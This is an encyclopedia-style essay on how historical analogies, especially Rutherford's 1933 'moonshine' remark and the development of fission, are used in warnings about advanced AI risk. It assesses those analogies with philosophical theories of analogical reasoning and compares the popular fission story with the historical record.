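# Historical Analogies in Warnings About Speculative Technology Risks

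## Warning about future technologies by pointing to the past

People who warn about a new technology often point to an earlier episode in which a similar warning proved right, because the technology they fear may not exist yet or may not have done the harm they expect. Their most common example is the discovery of nuclear fission and the atomic bomb that followed within seven years. This example comes up most often in warnings about advanced AI.

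A typical example is a 2022 entry to the *AI safety arguments competition*, which sought brief arguments to convince policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers that AI safety matters. The entry consists of two passages about physics. In the first, set in 1933, the eminent physicist Ernest Rutherford dismisses the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", at a time when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks. The second, which the entrant marked as an optional extra for machine-learning researchers, is set in 1942 on a squash court at the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi is in charge of a pile of graphite and uranium that should become the first nuclear reactor. The reaction will sustain itself if k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another, is at least one, and will die away otherwise. Fermi has calculated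 that k will reach one between layers 56 and 57.

Neither passage mentions AI. The entrant took both from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes by Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI. The reader has to infer the link, which is that a great expert ruled something out and other experts were doing it nine years later.

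Other entrants in the *AI safety arguments competition* used the same history. One quoted Rutherford's sentence and added only that he spoke shortly before the bomb was invented. Another imagined an oracle who announces that the study of atoms will one day let people destroy the world, asked how early preparations should have begun, and answered that 75 years with the bomb had not been enough. The Center for AI Safety's *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* reports that the competition received more than 800 entries, many of them drawn from existing work. The organisers published roughly the best tenth as points for others to reuse, which is one way a historical example becomes standard.

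### Fission from 1933 to 1945

Rutherford made the "moonshine" remark in a speech in September 1933. The next day, by the usual account, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might make atomic bombs. The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, took shape in 1942, and on 2 December Fermi's pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction. The first test explosion, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American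 aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and on Nagasaki on 9 August.

### Why people reach for a past case

Speculative risks are possible harms from a technology that nobody has built yet, or whose harm nobody has yet observed. An insurer can price fire coverage from the record of past fires, but speculative risks have no such record. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI has neither actuarial statistics like those used to assign a small yearly probability to an asteroid strike, nor a precise, confirmed model like those physicists use to rule out an accident. He thought this made an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less". The lack of evidence also leaves people who warn about these risks with little to show, whereas a past case is at least something that happened.

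The mechanism is usually unfamiliar too. In their call for *safety arguments*, the competition's organisers cautioned that policymakers may not know the latest advances in machine learning or have the background to follow the details. Most policymakers know what happened to Hiroshima even though they could not explain neutron multiplication.

A historical analogy can also make a speculative warning less embarrassing to take seriously. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has recalled that ten or twelve years earlier researchers would roll their eyes and walk away at any mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work. The Center for AI Safety quoted his recollection and hoped that talk of AI safety would gain acceptance as AGI had. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, complained in *The Adolescence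 of Technology* that at the peak of public worry in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices put people off with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. The essay itself opens with a scene from a science-fiction film. Historical cases show that an idea from science fiction can become real. Atomic bombs, for example, appeared in an H. G. Wells novel decades before anyone built one. One competition entrant used climate change in a similar way, inviting anyone who found AI risk too weird to imagine how strange global warming must have sounded at first. Such examples offer only weak reassurance, since plenty of ideas that sounded strange at first were also wrong.

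### Arguments, precedents and metaphors

An essay in UnHerd presents the fission argument from a layperson's point of view. Its writer asks the reader to imagine being an educated non-specialist in the early 1930s. The radiochemist Frederick Soddy thinks that splitting atoms could release enormous energy, while Rutherford thinks the idea is moonshine. The layperson cannot tell who is right and so ought to be uncertain, and uncertainty about a weapon that could destroy cities is frightening. The writer then applies the same reasoning to AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called its "godfathers", warn that it could lead to human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The layperson cannot tell who is right here either, and should therefore be somewhat scared.

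This is an analogical argument, an inference from known likenesses between two cases to a further likeness. Physics in 1933 is the source case, the familiar past episode, and AI today is the target case, the new and uncertain situation. Both involve a dispute between leading experts, an outsider who cannot settle it, and a flavour of science fiction. From these likenesses, the writer infers that confident dismissal would be a mistake today, as it was in 1933. The writer claims no more than that, and expects AI to turn out mostly for the better.

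A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. Many differences don't. For example, AI involves no uranium, but this doesn't affect the argument of the *UnHerd* essay. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, identifies the speed at which the two technologies spread as a difference that can matter a great deal. Fission requires rare materials and complex industrial facilities, whereas an AI model can spread at little cost once someone releases its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. This difference bears on the argument that governments can contain AI because they contained bomb materials, but not on the argument that eminent experts can be wrong, if that is all the comparison is meant to show. We therefore can't list the disanalogies between AI and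 the bomb until we know what the comparison is supposed to establish.

A historical precedent is a past decision or institution that someone offers as a model, or a warning, for a present one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarly literature, gives examples of both: Niels Bohr's wartime proposal for international control of atomic energy, offered as encouragement for ambitious AI schemes, and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, offered as a warning against schemes that lock in one side's technological lead. Unlike the fission argument, which concerns what a technology turned out to be, a precedent concerns what people did about it. Applying a precedent to the present still requires an argument by analogy.

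Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, defines a metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things that have something in common, and an analogy as a comparison "with a resulting predictive or explanatory effect". Calling an AI system a black box describes it as opaque, while saying that it will spread as nuclear weapons spread makes a prediction. Maas still uses the two words more or less interchangeably, because people seem to process both in similar ways, and adds that in some sense neither can be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable when cataloguing language but not when judging a warning, because someone who reasons from 1933 to a conclusion about AI has made a claim that may be false.

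In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an analogy is an illustration or an argument. The phrase "AI Hiroshima" can be a vivid name for any large disaster, or shorthand for an argument about how governments would respond to one.

### How common the practice is

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups, according to whether they emphasise what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what side effects it has. Most are metaphors, such as AI as a brain, an alien, a parrot or a mirror. Only a few refer to a past technology or episode, among them nuclear weapons, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the industrial revolution. According to Maas, comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws policymakers' attention to races between states and to proliferation, while comparing it to electricity draws their attention to industrial uses and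 to who gains and who loses.

The catalogue shows the variety of comparisons but not how often people use each one. The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has "won out" over its rivals and is now "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. The evidence consists of examples, mostly from American officials. A 2024 report to Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Ordinary people may well use other comparisons. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of the research, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that tracked more than 12,000 metaphors from a representative American sample over twelve months. The study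 found that people increasingly described AI as humanlike and warm.

Commentators, at least, often warn about future technologies by pointing to the past. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (August 2026) called Hiroshima "the most obvious historical analogy" for an AI disaster, and feared that even a disaster on that scale would not bring humanity together. Garton Ash also noted a difference between the two technologies: a handful of states tightly controlled the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies competing for profit are developing AI.

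Three months later the legal scholar Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, turned to Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to understand why people at AI companies keep working towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, when many of them think it might destroy civilisation. Tallarita called the bomb's makers "perhaps the only precedent" and found their reasons eerily familiar. Tallarita concluded that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it, but allowed that history does not repeat itself exactly. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece published by Common Dreams on 4 December, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same project, arguing that scientists have considerable influence over what they build and a moral responsibility to match. Because the bomb project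 has been used to support both conclusions, it cannot settle the matter on its own.

Sceptics also use history. The title of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, likens fear of AI to the alarm over Covid, which Lind regards as a panic.

Fission is not the only common analogy. People who worry about new biology cite recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, which biologists partly suspended in 1974 while they considered its dangers. Asbestos is the example of a useful material whose harm becomes clear only after it is in wide use, and Maas notes that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms significantly influenced the early debate about nanotechnology. Leaded petrol is the example of an early warning that industry dismissed. Public-health specialists objected to it in the 1920s, but most countries kept selling it for another half-century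 or more. In computer security the usual phrase is "cyber Pearl Harbor", which Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, used in 2012 to warn of a surprise attack on power grids and transport.

### Five jobs for an analogy

Speakers put these comparisons to at least five uses, often several at once.

| Job | What the speaker wants the listener to accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain attention | The subject deserves a hearing | The phrase "AI Hiroshima" in Garton Ash |
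| Show possibility | This kind of thing can happen, even if experts deny it | Rutherford's "moonshine" remark |
| Estimate likelihood | This kind of thing is probable here | The inference in Tallarita that someone will build superintelligence |
| Explain a mechanism | The new thing works as the old one did | Fermi's k, as a picture of a process that feeds itself |
| Recommend a policy | What people did then, or should have done, is right now | The "Manhattan Project-like program" that Gibbons cites |

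Historical analogies need different support depending on their purpose. A vivid story is enough to gain attention, and one true case, however unusual, is enough to show that something is possible. Estimating likelihood requires a set of comparable cases and some idea of how many of them turned out the same way. An explanation requires the past and future mechanisms to match in the parts that produce the outcome. Recommending a policy requires evidence that the policy worked, or would have worked, and that the conditions it depended on are present again.

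A historical analogy can mislead when it is credible for one purpose and a writer relies on that credibility for another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is unusually open about its reasons for relying on nuclear arms control, and concedes that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly. It chose the nuclear case because the stakes are comparable, because the case offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each side could verify, and because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes it an efficient place to start. Chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards might also have been useful, but using several frameworks at once would have fragmented the argument. The record of verified agreements is evidence about policy, since it shows that enemies can sometimes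 check on each other. The shared intuitions make the analogy easier to explain to researchers, but they would do so even if the nuclear case were a poor guide to AI.

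## How an argument from a past case works and how to test it

An argument from a past case has a standard form. The source case S has features A and B. The target case T has feature A. Therefore T probably has B too. In the Ernest Rutherford example, S is atomic energy in 1933, A is that a leading expert dismissed it, and B is that it arrived within about a decade. T is superintelligence, which some leading experts have also dismissed. By this reasoning, superintelligence will probably arrive soon.

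Paul Bartha's article *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives nearly the same scheme and notes that true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. Bad analogies fit the scheme as well as good ones. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle, but nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling which are valid.

The word "probably" is part of the difficulty, because analogies differ in how strongly they support a conclusion. Some support firm predictions. Engineers can estimate the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Other analogies show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable"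 to think they might have inhabitants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises distinguishing these two kinds of support, since an idea can be worth investigating without being likely.

People draw at least four conclusions from Rutherford's mistake, each stronger than the one before:

1. Experts can be wrong.
2. An expert's dismissal of this technology does not prove that we are safe.
3. This technology is likely to arrive.
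4. It will be catastrophic.

### Sorting likenesses and differences

In a 1921 treatise on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the features that two cases share the "positive analogy" and the features that only one of them has the "negative analogy". The "neutral analogy" consists of features of the source case that are not yet known to be present or absent in the target. (The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Keynes with all three terms, but the philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, traces only "positive" and "negative" to him.) Feature B always starts in the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to infer.

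| Atomic energy after 1933 | Superintelligence | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A leading scientist dismissed it | Some leading AI researchers have dismissed it | Positive |
| It appeared in fiction first | It appeared in fiction first | Positive |
| It requires rare materials and large plants | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy it cheaply | Negative |
| A few governments controlled its development | Competing companies are developing it | Negative |
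| It worked within about a decade of the dismissal | Unknown | Neutral |
| A government used it to destroy two cities | Unknown | Neutral |

The comparison in the first row of the table depends on loose wording. The remarks by Rutherford and Yann LeCun match if we describe each as a leading expert dismissing something, but they match much less well if we specify that Rutherford dismissed a source of power and LeCun dismissed a danger.

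Counting the properties that two cases share is not a reliable way to judge whether they share another. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in some further property is 0.9. But there is no fixed way to count properties, because one can split or merge them at will. The listed properties are also not a random sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presentation of an analogy "always partisan", because advocates emphasise the likenesses and critics emphasise the differences.

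Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. Similarly, atomic bombs and superintelligence have both appeared in novels, but this is no reason to expect superintelligence unless appearing in novels is connected to whether a technology works.

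### The link inside the source case

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions that would rule out irrelevant similarities. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, an argument that the moon might have human inhabitants because it is spherical like the Earth, which has them. The comparison involves relations between the two bodies, such as their common shape, and relations within one body, such as people's dependence on air. The argument fails despite the common shape because people need air and the moon has no atmosphere.

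Hesse required three things of a good analogy. Some of the similarities between the two cases must be observable. The features of the source case must be causally related to each other. And the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source.

The inference from Rutherford to the arrival of superintelligence easily satisfies the first requirement, since anyone can look up his scornful remark. It fails the causal requirement because uranium would have split whatever Rutherford thought of atomic power. His speech may have provoked Leo Szilard into thinking about chain reactions, but that would explain only why Szilard had the idea when he did, not why it worked.

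Critics have found Hesse's conditions too strict, because mathematicians argue fruitfully by analogy about objects that nobody can observe. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. In 1749 he suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but the argument still gave good reason to test the idea. The word "essential" is also a problem, because a difference that is essential to one conclusion can be irrelevant to another.

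Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) replaces Hesse's conditions with two tests. The first, "prior association", requires the person making the argument to state a clear connection between A and B in the source case. The connection may be a cause, a mathematical proof, an explanation or a strong statistical correlation. The second, "potential for generalisation", requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. This means the target must have no known critical disanalogy, which is a difference that removes something the connection depends on.

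For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube might have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha's method starts with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, and x + y = c, then the area is x(c − x). This is largest when its derivative, c − 2x, is zero, so x = c/2 and the sides are equal. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about maxima. Boxes have a formula for volume, a fixed surface area and a similar theorem about functions of two variables. Nothing the proof needs is obviously missing, so the conjecture about cubes is worth pursuing, and it turns out to be true. Rectangles and boxes differ in other ways, but the proof does not depend on those differences.

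Rutherford's "moonshine" remark has no comparable connection to the arrival of atomic energy. A better version of the argument focuses on the reasons experts gave. Anders Sandberg's *Don't Worry* examines a 1940 article in Scientific American in which J. Harrington assured readers that nuclear chain reactions were nothing to fear. French physicists had started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, and it had died out. According to Harrington, the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. The physicists cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it "very likely true in general".

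Engineers then changed the conditions. A reactor can work because a moderator slows the neutrons down, and a bomb uses material that fast neutrons can split. As Sandberg puts it, the natural state is "not a reliable indicator of the technical state". Harrington's reassurance would have been sound if nobody could change the conditions, or if the result had extrapolated smoothly to new ones. Sandberg adds that an impossibility is reassuring only if it bears on the danger. For example, even if AI will always make things up, it could still be dangerous, just as people who make things up can be.

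This version of the argument states the link between A and B. Experts inferred that a technology was safe because existing methods did not produce the dangerous result (A), and the inference failed (B) because engineers could change the methods. The same link could well hold for anyone who argues that AI is safe because present systems are too unreliable to improve themselves, since engineers are constantly changing those systems. The argument therefore passes both of Bartha's tests. It does not apply to experts with a different kind of reason, such as an argument that would apply to AI of any design. It supports the claim that a particular reassurance is weak, which falls well short of showing that superintelligence is coming.

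### Shared relations and shared surfaces

Psychologists have a similar view of what makes an analogy useful. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. In Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory, shared relations matter more than shared surface features, and relations that form a connected system matter more than isolated ones.

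People who know little about a subject tend to notice its surface features. The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018) reports that undergraduates new to physics group problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on a slope, while experts group them by the principle that solves them. In the Rutherford story, the surface features are an eminent scientist and a memorable word, "moonshine". Harrington's article describes the underlying pattern: a method fails, experts conclude that every method will fail, and somebody finds another method. That pattern could occur in a field with no atoms and no famous names. A policymaker who has heard only about "moonshine" is likely to look for scornful experts, when it would be more useful to ask why they are scornful.

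Even when an analogy matches relations, a closer match can make its conclusion less plausible if the matching feature counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a 1993 argument by the planetary scientist Christopher McKay that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is very cold and resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. By Gentner's standard, the analogy should therefore favour life on Mars now over life then. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was the better prospect.

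Expert dismissal may be such a feature. Suppose every leading AI researcher dismissed superintelligence as flatly as Rutherford dismissed atomic power. The situation would be more like that of 1933, but the case for expecting superintelligence would be weaker, because experts usually know something about their own subject.

### What one mistaken expert can show

One case is enough to show that leading experts can be wrong. If Rutherford was a leading expert and was wrong about atomic power, his case is an existence proof, which shows that such mistakes can happen but not how often they do. The argument requires only that the history be accurate. It doesn't depend on any similarity between physics and AI, so it is hardly an analogy. But it refutes only the view that leading experts never make such mistakes, and probably few people hold that view.

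An expert's dismissal of a danger does not prove safety. Suppose a minister is confident that AI is safe only because a famous researcher finds the danger ridiculous. The researcher's opinion would be proof only if leading experts were never wrong to dismiss something, and Rutherford is a counterexample.

Rutherford's mistake does not weaken a minister's other grounds for confidence, such as a calculation or a series of tests. Even the bare dismissal remains evidence, though its weight depends on how often such dismissals turn out to be wrong. The *UnHerd* essay argues for little more than uncertainty, and justifies fear only by adding that the possible harm is enormous. That addition is reasonable, but it rests on the stakes and would be just as strong if Rutherford had said nothing.

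It takes much more to show that the technology is likely to arrive. One way is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and find the base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Rutherford is only one case in the class, which isn't enough to establish a rate. The other way is to describe a mechanism, by showing that superintelligence is physically possible, that researchers have a workable route to it, and that somebody has the money and motive to follow that route to the end.

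Aristotle described a form of argument that makes the missing premise easy to see. An Athenian who wants to avoid war with Thebes points out that the Thebans' war against their neighbours in Phocis was an evil. The Athenian infers that wars against neighbours are evil, and therefore that war with Thebes, a neighbour of Athens, would be too. The conclusion depends on the general claim about neighbours, which is supported by only one war. If the Athenian could establish that claim by other means, the example of Phocis would be unnecessary. Likewise, anyone who could establish that technologies like superintelligence usually arrive despite expert dismissal would not need to cite Rutherford.

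Generalising from one case is sometimes legitimate. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a single careful experiment can be enough when scientists control the materials and know the background conditions. Nobody has that control over the history of inventions. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell suggested another way to make the inference strict, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with used cars. If year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history fully determine what a buyer will pay, then two cars that match on all of them are worth the same to that buyer. Nobody has a similar list of factors that determine whether a dismissed technology will arrive, and an expert's opinion would be an odd factor to include.

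Repeating the Rutherford story to people who already know it does not give them new evidence either. In the usual Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, only if Pr(H | E and K) is greater than Pr(H | K). For these people, E is already part of K, so the two probabilities are equal. Analogies can still lead people to take seriously a hypothesis they had never considered. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, concludes that an analogy cannot confirm a claim and shows only that the claim is "worthy of investigation".

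Arguing that a technology will be catastrophic takes all the premises needed to argue that it will arrive, plus several more. The extra premises cover how the technology would cause harm, why the people in charge would cause that harm or fail to prevent it, and why defences would not be enough. If, hypothetically, superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, the chance of such a catastrophe would be 10%, because the probabilities multiply. A person could therefore accept that superintelligence is likely and still think catastrophe unlikely.

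The source case is also less helpful here than it seems. According to Harrington, people in 1940 worried that uranium samples in the laboratories at Columbia University might blow up New York. No such accident happened. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities five years later, after a government had deliberately built them and ordered their use in a war. That history better supports a warning that people will use AI as a weapon than a warning that AI will escape its makers' control. An analogy also cannot support a conclusion about harm that the source case lacks. The atomic bomb did not end humanity, so anyone who argues from it to human extinction has to justify the extra harm on other grounds.

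### Local facts and unknown targets

Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, which grew and then merged with the lit part. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sun in the same way at dawn, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. He also found depressions that looked like seas, but the moon has no seas. The inferences to mountains and to seas both compare the moon with Earth and have the same form, but only the first is correct.

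According to Norton, the inference about mountains worked because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on the moon, as they do on Earth. He calls this a "fact of analogy". The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and a person's nose lit by a lantern would have done as well. Such a fact has to be true of the target itself, and investigating it is how to strengthen the analogy. Norton's earlier paper *A Material Theory of Induction* makes the same point about inductive reasoning in general: "In learning more facts, we extend our inductive reach".

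One of Norton's examples is nuclear fission. When Meitner and Frisch explained the splitting of uranium, they compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, and something similar holds a nucleus together, while the electric charge of its protons pushes it apart. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler turned the comparison into a quantitative theory. In a later version of the calculation, a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For the most common form of uranium, this ratio is 92² / 238, or about 35.6, which is close enough to the limit to explain why it splits so readily.

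The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed the similarities and differences between a nucleus and a drop, and judged that the analogy was probably "only very superficial". They then tested the analogy by comparing its predictions with measurements, rather than by weighing one list against the other. Its predictions were poor for the energy levels of excited nuclei but good for the limit at which nuclei split. Only measurement could show which questions the analogy was a good guide to.

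Nobody can do the same for a technology that does not exist. If the relevant facts about superintelligence are unknown, the fact of analogy is a guess, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that guess. Learning more about Rutherford would not help, since the missing facts concern AI. Someone who accepts Norton's view and wants to show that superintelligence is likely or dangerous therefore has to study AI. This does not settle whether direct argument should replace the analogy altogether.

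Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, replies that researchers often use an analogy before they know the fact that would justify it, and that they use it in order to find that fact. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might give off light as a tuning fork gives off sound, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies in hydrogen's spectrum. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. The idea failed, but many people had found it plausible, and it gave them something to test. Such an argument would have no support under Norton's account, while Bartha's would allow it only as showing a serious possibility.

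A weakness of Bartha's more generous standard is that it becomes easier to meet the less we know about the target. His tests require that at least one important feature of the source also hold in the target, and that none be known to be missing. The less we know about the target, the less likely we are to know of anything missing. Easwaran worried that a single shared feature could be enough, but accepted this after considering Bartha's example of a used-car buyer. If a red 2006 Toyota Prius is a serious option, then so is a car that the buyer knows only to be a red Toyota, since it might be just as good.

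The car buyer can inspect the car, and scientists could eventually inspect the planets that Reid thought might be inhabited. They found that Mars has no liquid water and almost no air, which weakened the comparison with Earth, and then found that it had both billions of years ago, which partly revived it. Nobody can yet inspect a superintelligence. People can inspect current systems, but they then need a reason to think that future systems will resemble them, an assumption that failed for chain reactions in 1940.

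## The fission story compared with the historical record

The popular version of the fission story runs roughly as follows. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, calls atomic power "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard steps off a kerb in London and sees how to make an atomic bomb. He patents the idea in secret and tries to warn his colleagues, who ignore him. In 1939 Enrico Fermi answers him with "Nuts!" and is 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium is impossible, three years before he produces one. Szilard persuades most physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results from Hitler, but a Frenchman publishes anyway. Szilard then gets Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, who starts the Manhattan Project.

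Yudkowsky and other writers on AI have drawn lessons from these anecdotes. Much of the story is true, but its most vivid scenes depend on Szilard's memory alone. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) told the stories of the London street and of "Nuts!" in conversations that his wife taped around 1960, more than twenty years after the events. Richard Rhodes then opened his 1986 history of the bomb with the scene at the kerb, which Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* calls a very memorable beginning.

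### What Rutherford said

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 in Leicester, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Times reported the speech the next day, and the physics blog Backreaction reproduces the passage in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Rutherford said that physicists might get "very much more energy than the proton supplied", but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called the method "very poor and inefficient" and said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine".

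The proton he mentioned came from a machine. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, had used high voltages to fire protons at lithium. A lithium nucleus hit by a proton split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electron volts, many times the proton's own energy. Almost all the protons missed. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, puts the success rate at one proton in a hundred million. If each proton carries a million electron volts, a hundred million of them carry 10¹⁴ electron volts and release 1.7 × 10⁷, about one six-millionth of the energy put in. Newspaper readers could have known this, because the headline of the New York Times' *ATOM TORN APART, YIELDING 60% MORE ENERGY THAN USED* (1932) also states that the experiment worked only once in every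 10,000,000 attempts.

Rutherford was right about proton beams, and no power station has ever worked that way. Europhysics News (2011) likewise notes that his statement is true of single reactions, and that it took a chain reaction to change the situation. Since the Cockcroft and Walton experiment, the press had been promising boundless energy and an end to manual labour, and Badash and colleagues think irritation with these promises probably prompted his remark.

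Nobody is sure of Rutherford's exact words. Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* has a different wording and credits it to the same issue of The Times. The report in Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), puts "the merest moonshine" directly after a passage on beams of fast particles. In Rutherford's native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933) reported two days after the speech, under the heading "A theory exploded", that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Badash and colleagues quote another version, in which Rutherford limits his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". Invention and Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he stressed this limit. If he did, he was describing the methods of 1933 rather than predicting the future.

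Rutherford did also make the prediction. The editors of Szilard's recollections quote a passage from a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says that nobody can control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and that "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". That prediction was wrong. It is less quotable than "moonshine", but it is the better citation for showing that leading experts can be mistaken.

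Some physicists disagreed with Rutherford at the time. When the Associated Press asked for reactions to his speech, Isidor Rabi of Columbia University agreed with him, but H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had run out of fundamental discoveries. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and meant to improve the aim. Lawrence was more hopeful than Rutherford, but about the wrong method. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau came much closer to the right one. He thought that charged particles would not work, but that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". But in 1936 Niels Bohr told the Danish academy that the more physicists learned, the more remote the goal seemed.

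Rutherford was dismissing a source of power, so a closer match for someone who dismisses the dangers of AI is Robert Millikan, the Nobel laureate who led the California Institute of Technology. After a bishop suggested in 1927, not entirely seriously, that physicists and chemists take ten years off, Millikan attacked the idea that a scientist might blow up the globe. He was convinced that the creator had made the world foolproof and that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage". Badash and colleagues grant that measurements of atomic masses supported him, since they showed that only the heavy elements, which make up less than 1% of all matter, would release energy by breaking up. But 1% of the earth's crust is still a lot of material, and Millikan also overlooked the energy that light nuclei release when they fuse.

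### The theory that Rutherford was hiding a fear

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew more than he admitted. Backreaction quotes Jenkin's conclusion that Rutherford's later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the arrival of a terrible new weapon. If Jenkin is right, the "moonshine" remark was a cover story and is not evidence of expert error.

There is some evidence that Rutherford thought atomic energy might be used in war. In 1916, during the First World War, he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release it until people had learned to live in peace. At a Royal Society party around 1930, he took aside Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey believed he meant it, but Badash and colleagues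 cannot tell whether Rutherford was revealing an intuition or making conversation.

The evidence against the theory is better. Rutherford had long been sceptical. In 1914 he said the prospect of atomic bombs like those in H. G. Wells's new novel did not look at all promising. In a private letter he told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry, since atoms that could blow up would have done so long ago on such an ancient planet. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he wrote. Above all, he discussed the dangerous route in public and told an audience what was missing, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted to conceal the way to a bomb. The *Nature* report of the "moonshine" speech calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". In a lecture in January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity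 without spending much energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise credits him with knowing in the 1930s that a plentiful source of neutrons was the missing piece.

Rutherford seems to have thought atomic power very unlikely without ruling it out. This makes him a less striking example than the popular story suggests, though probably a more typical expert.

### Szilard's idea and his patent

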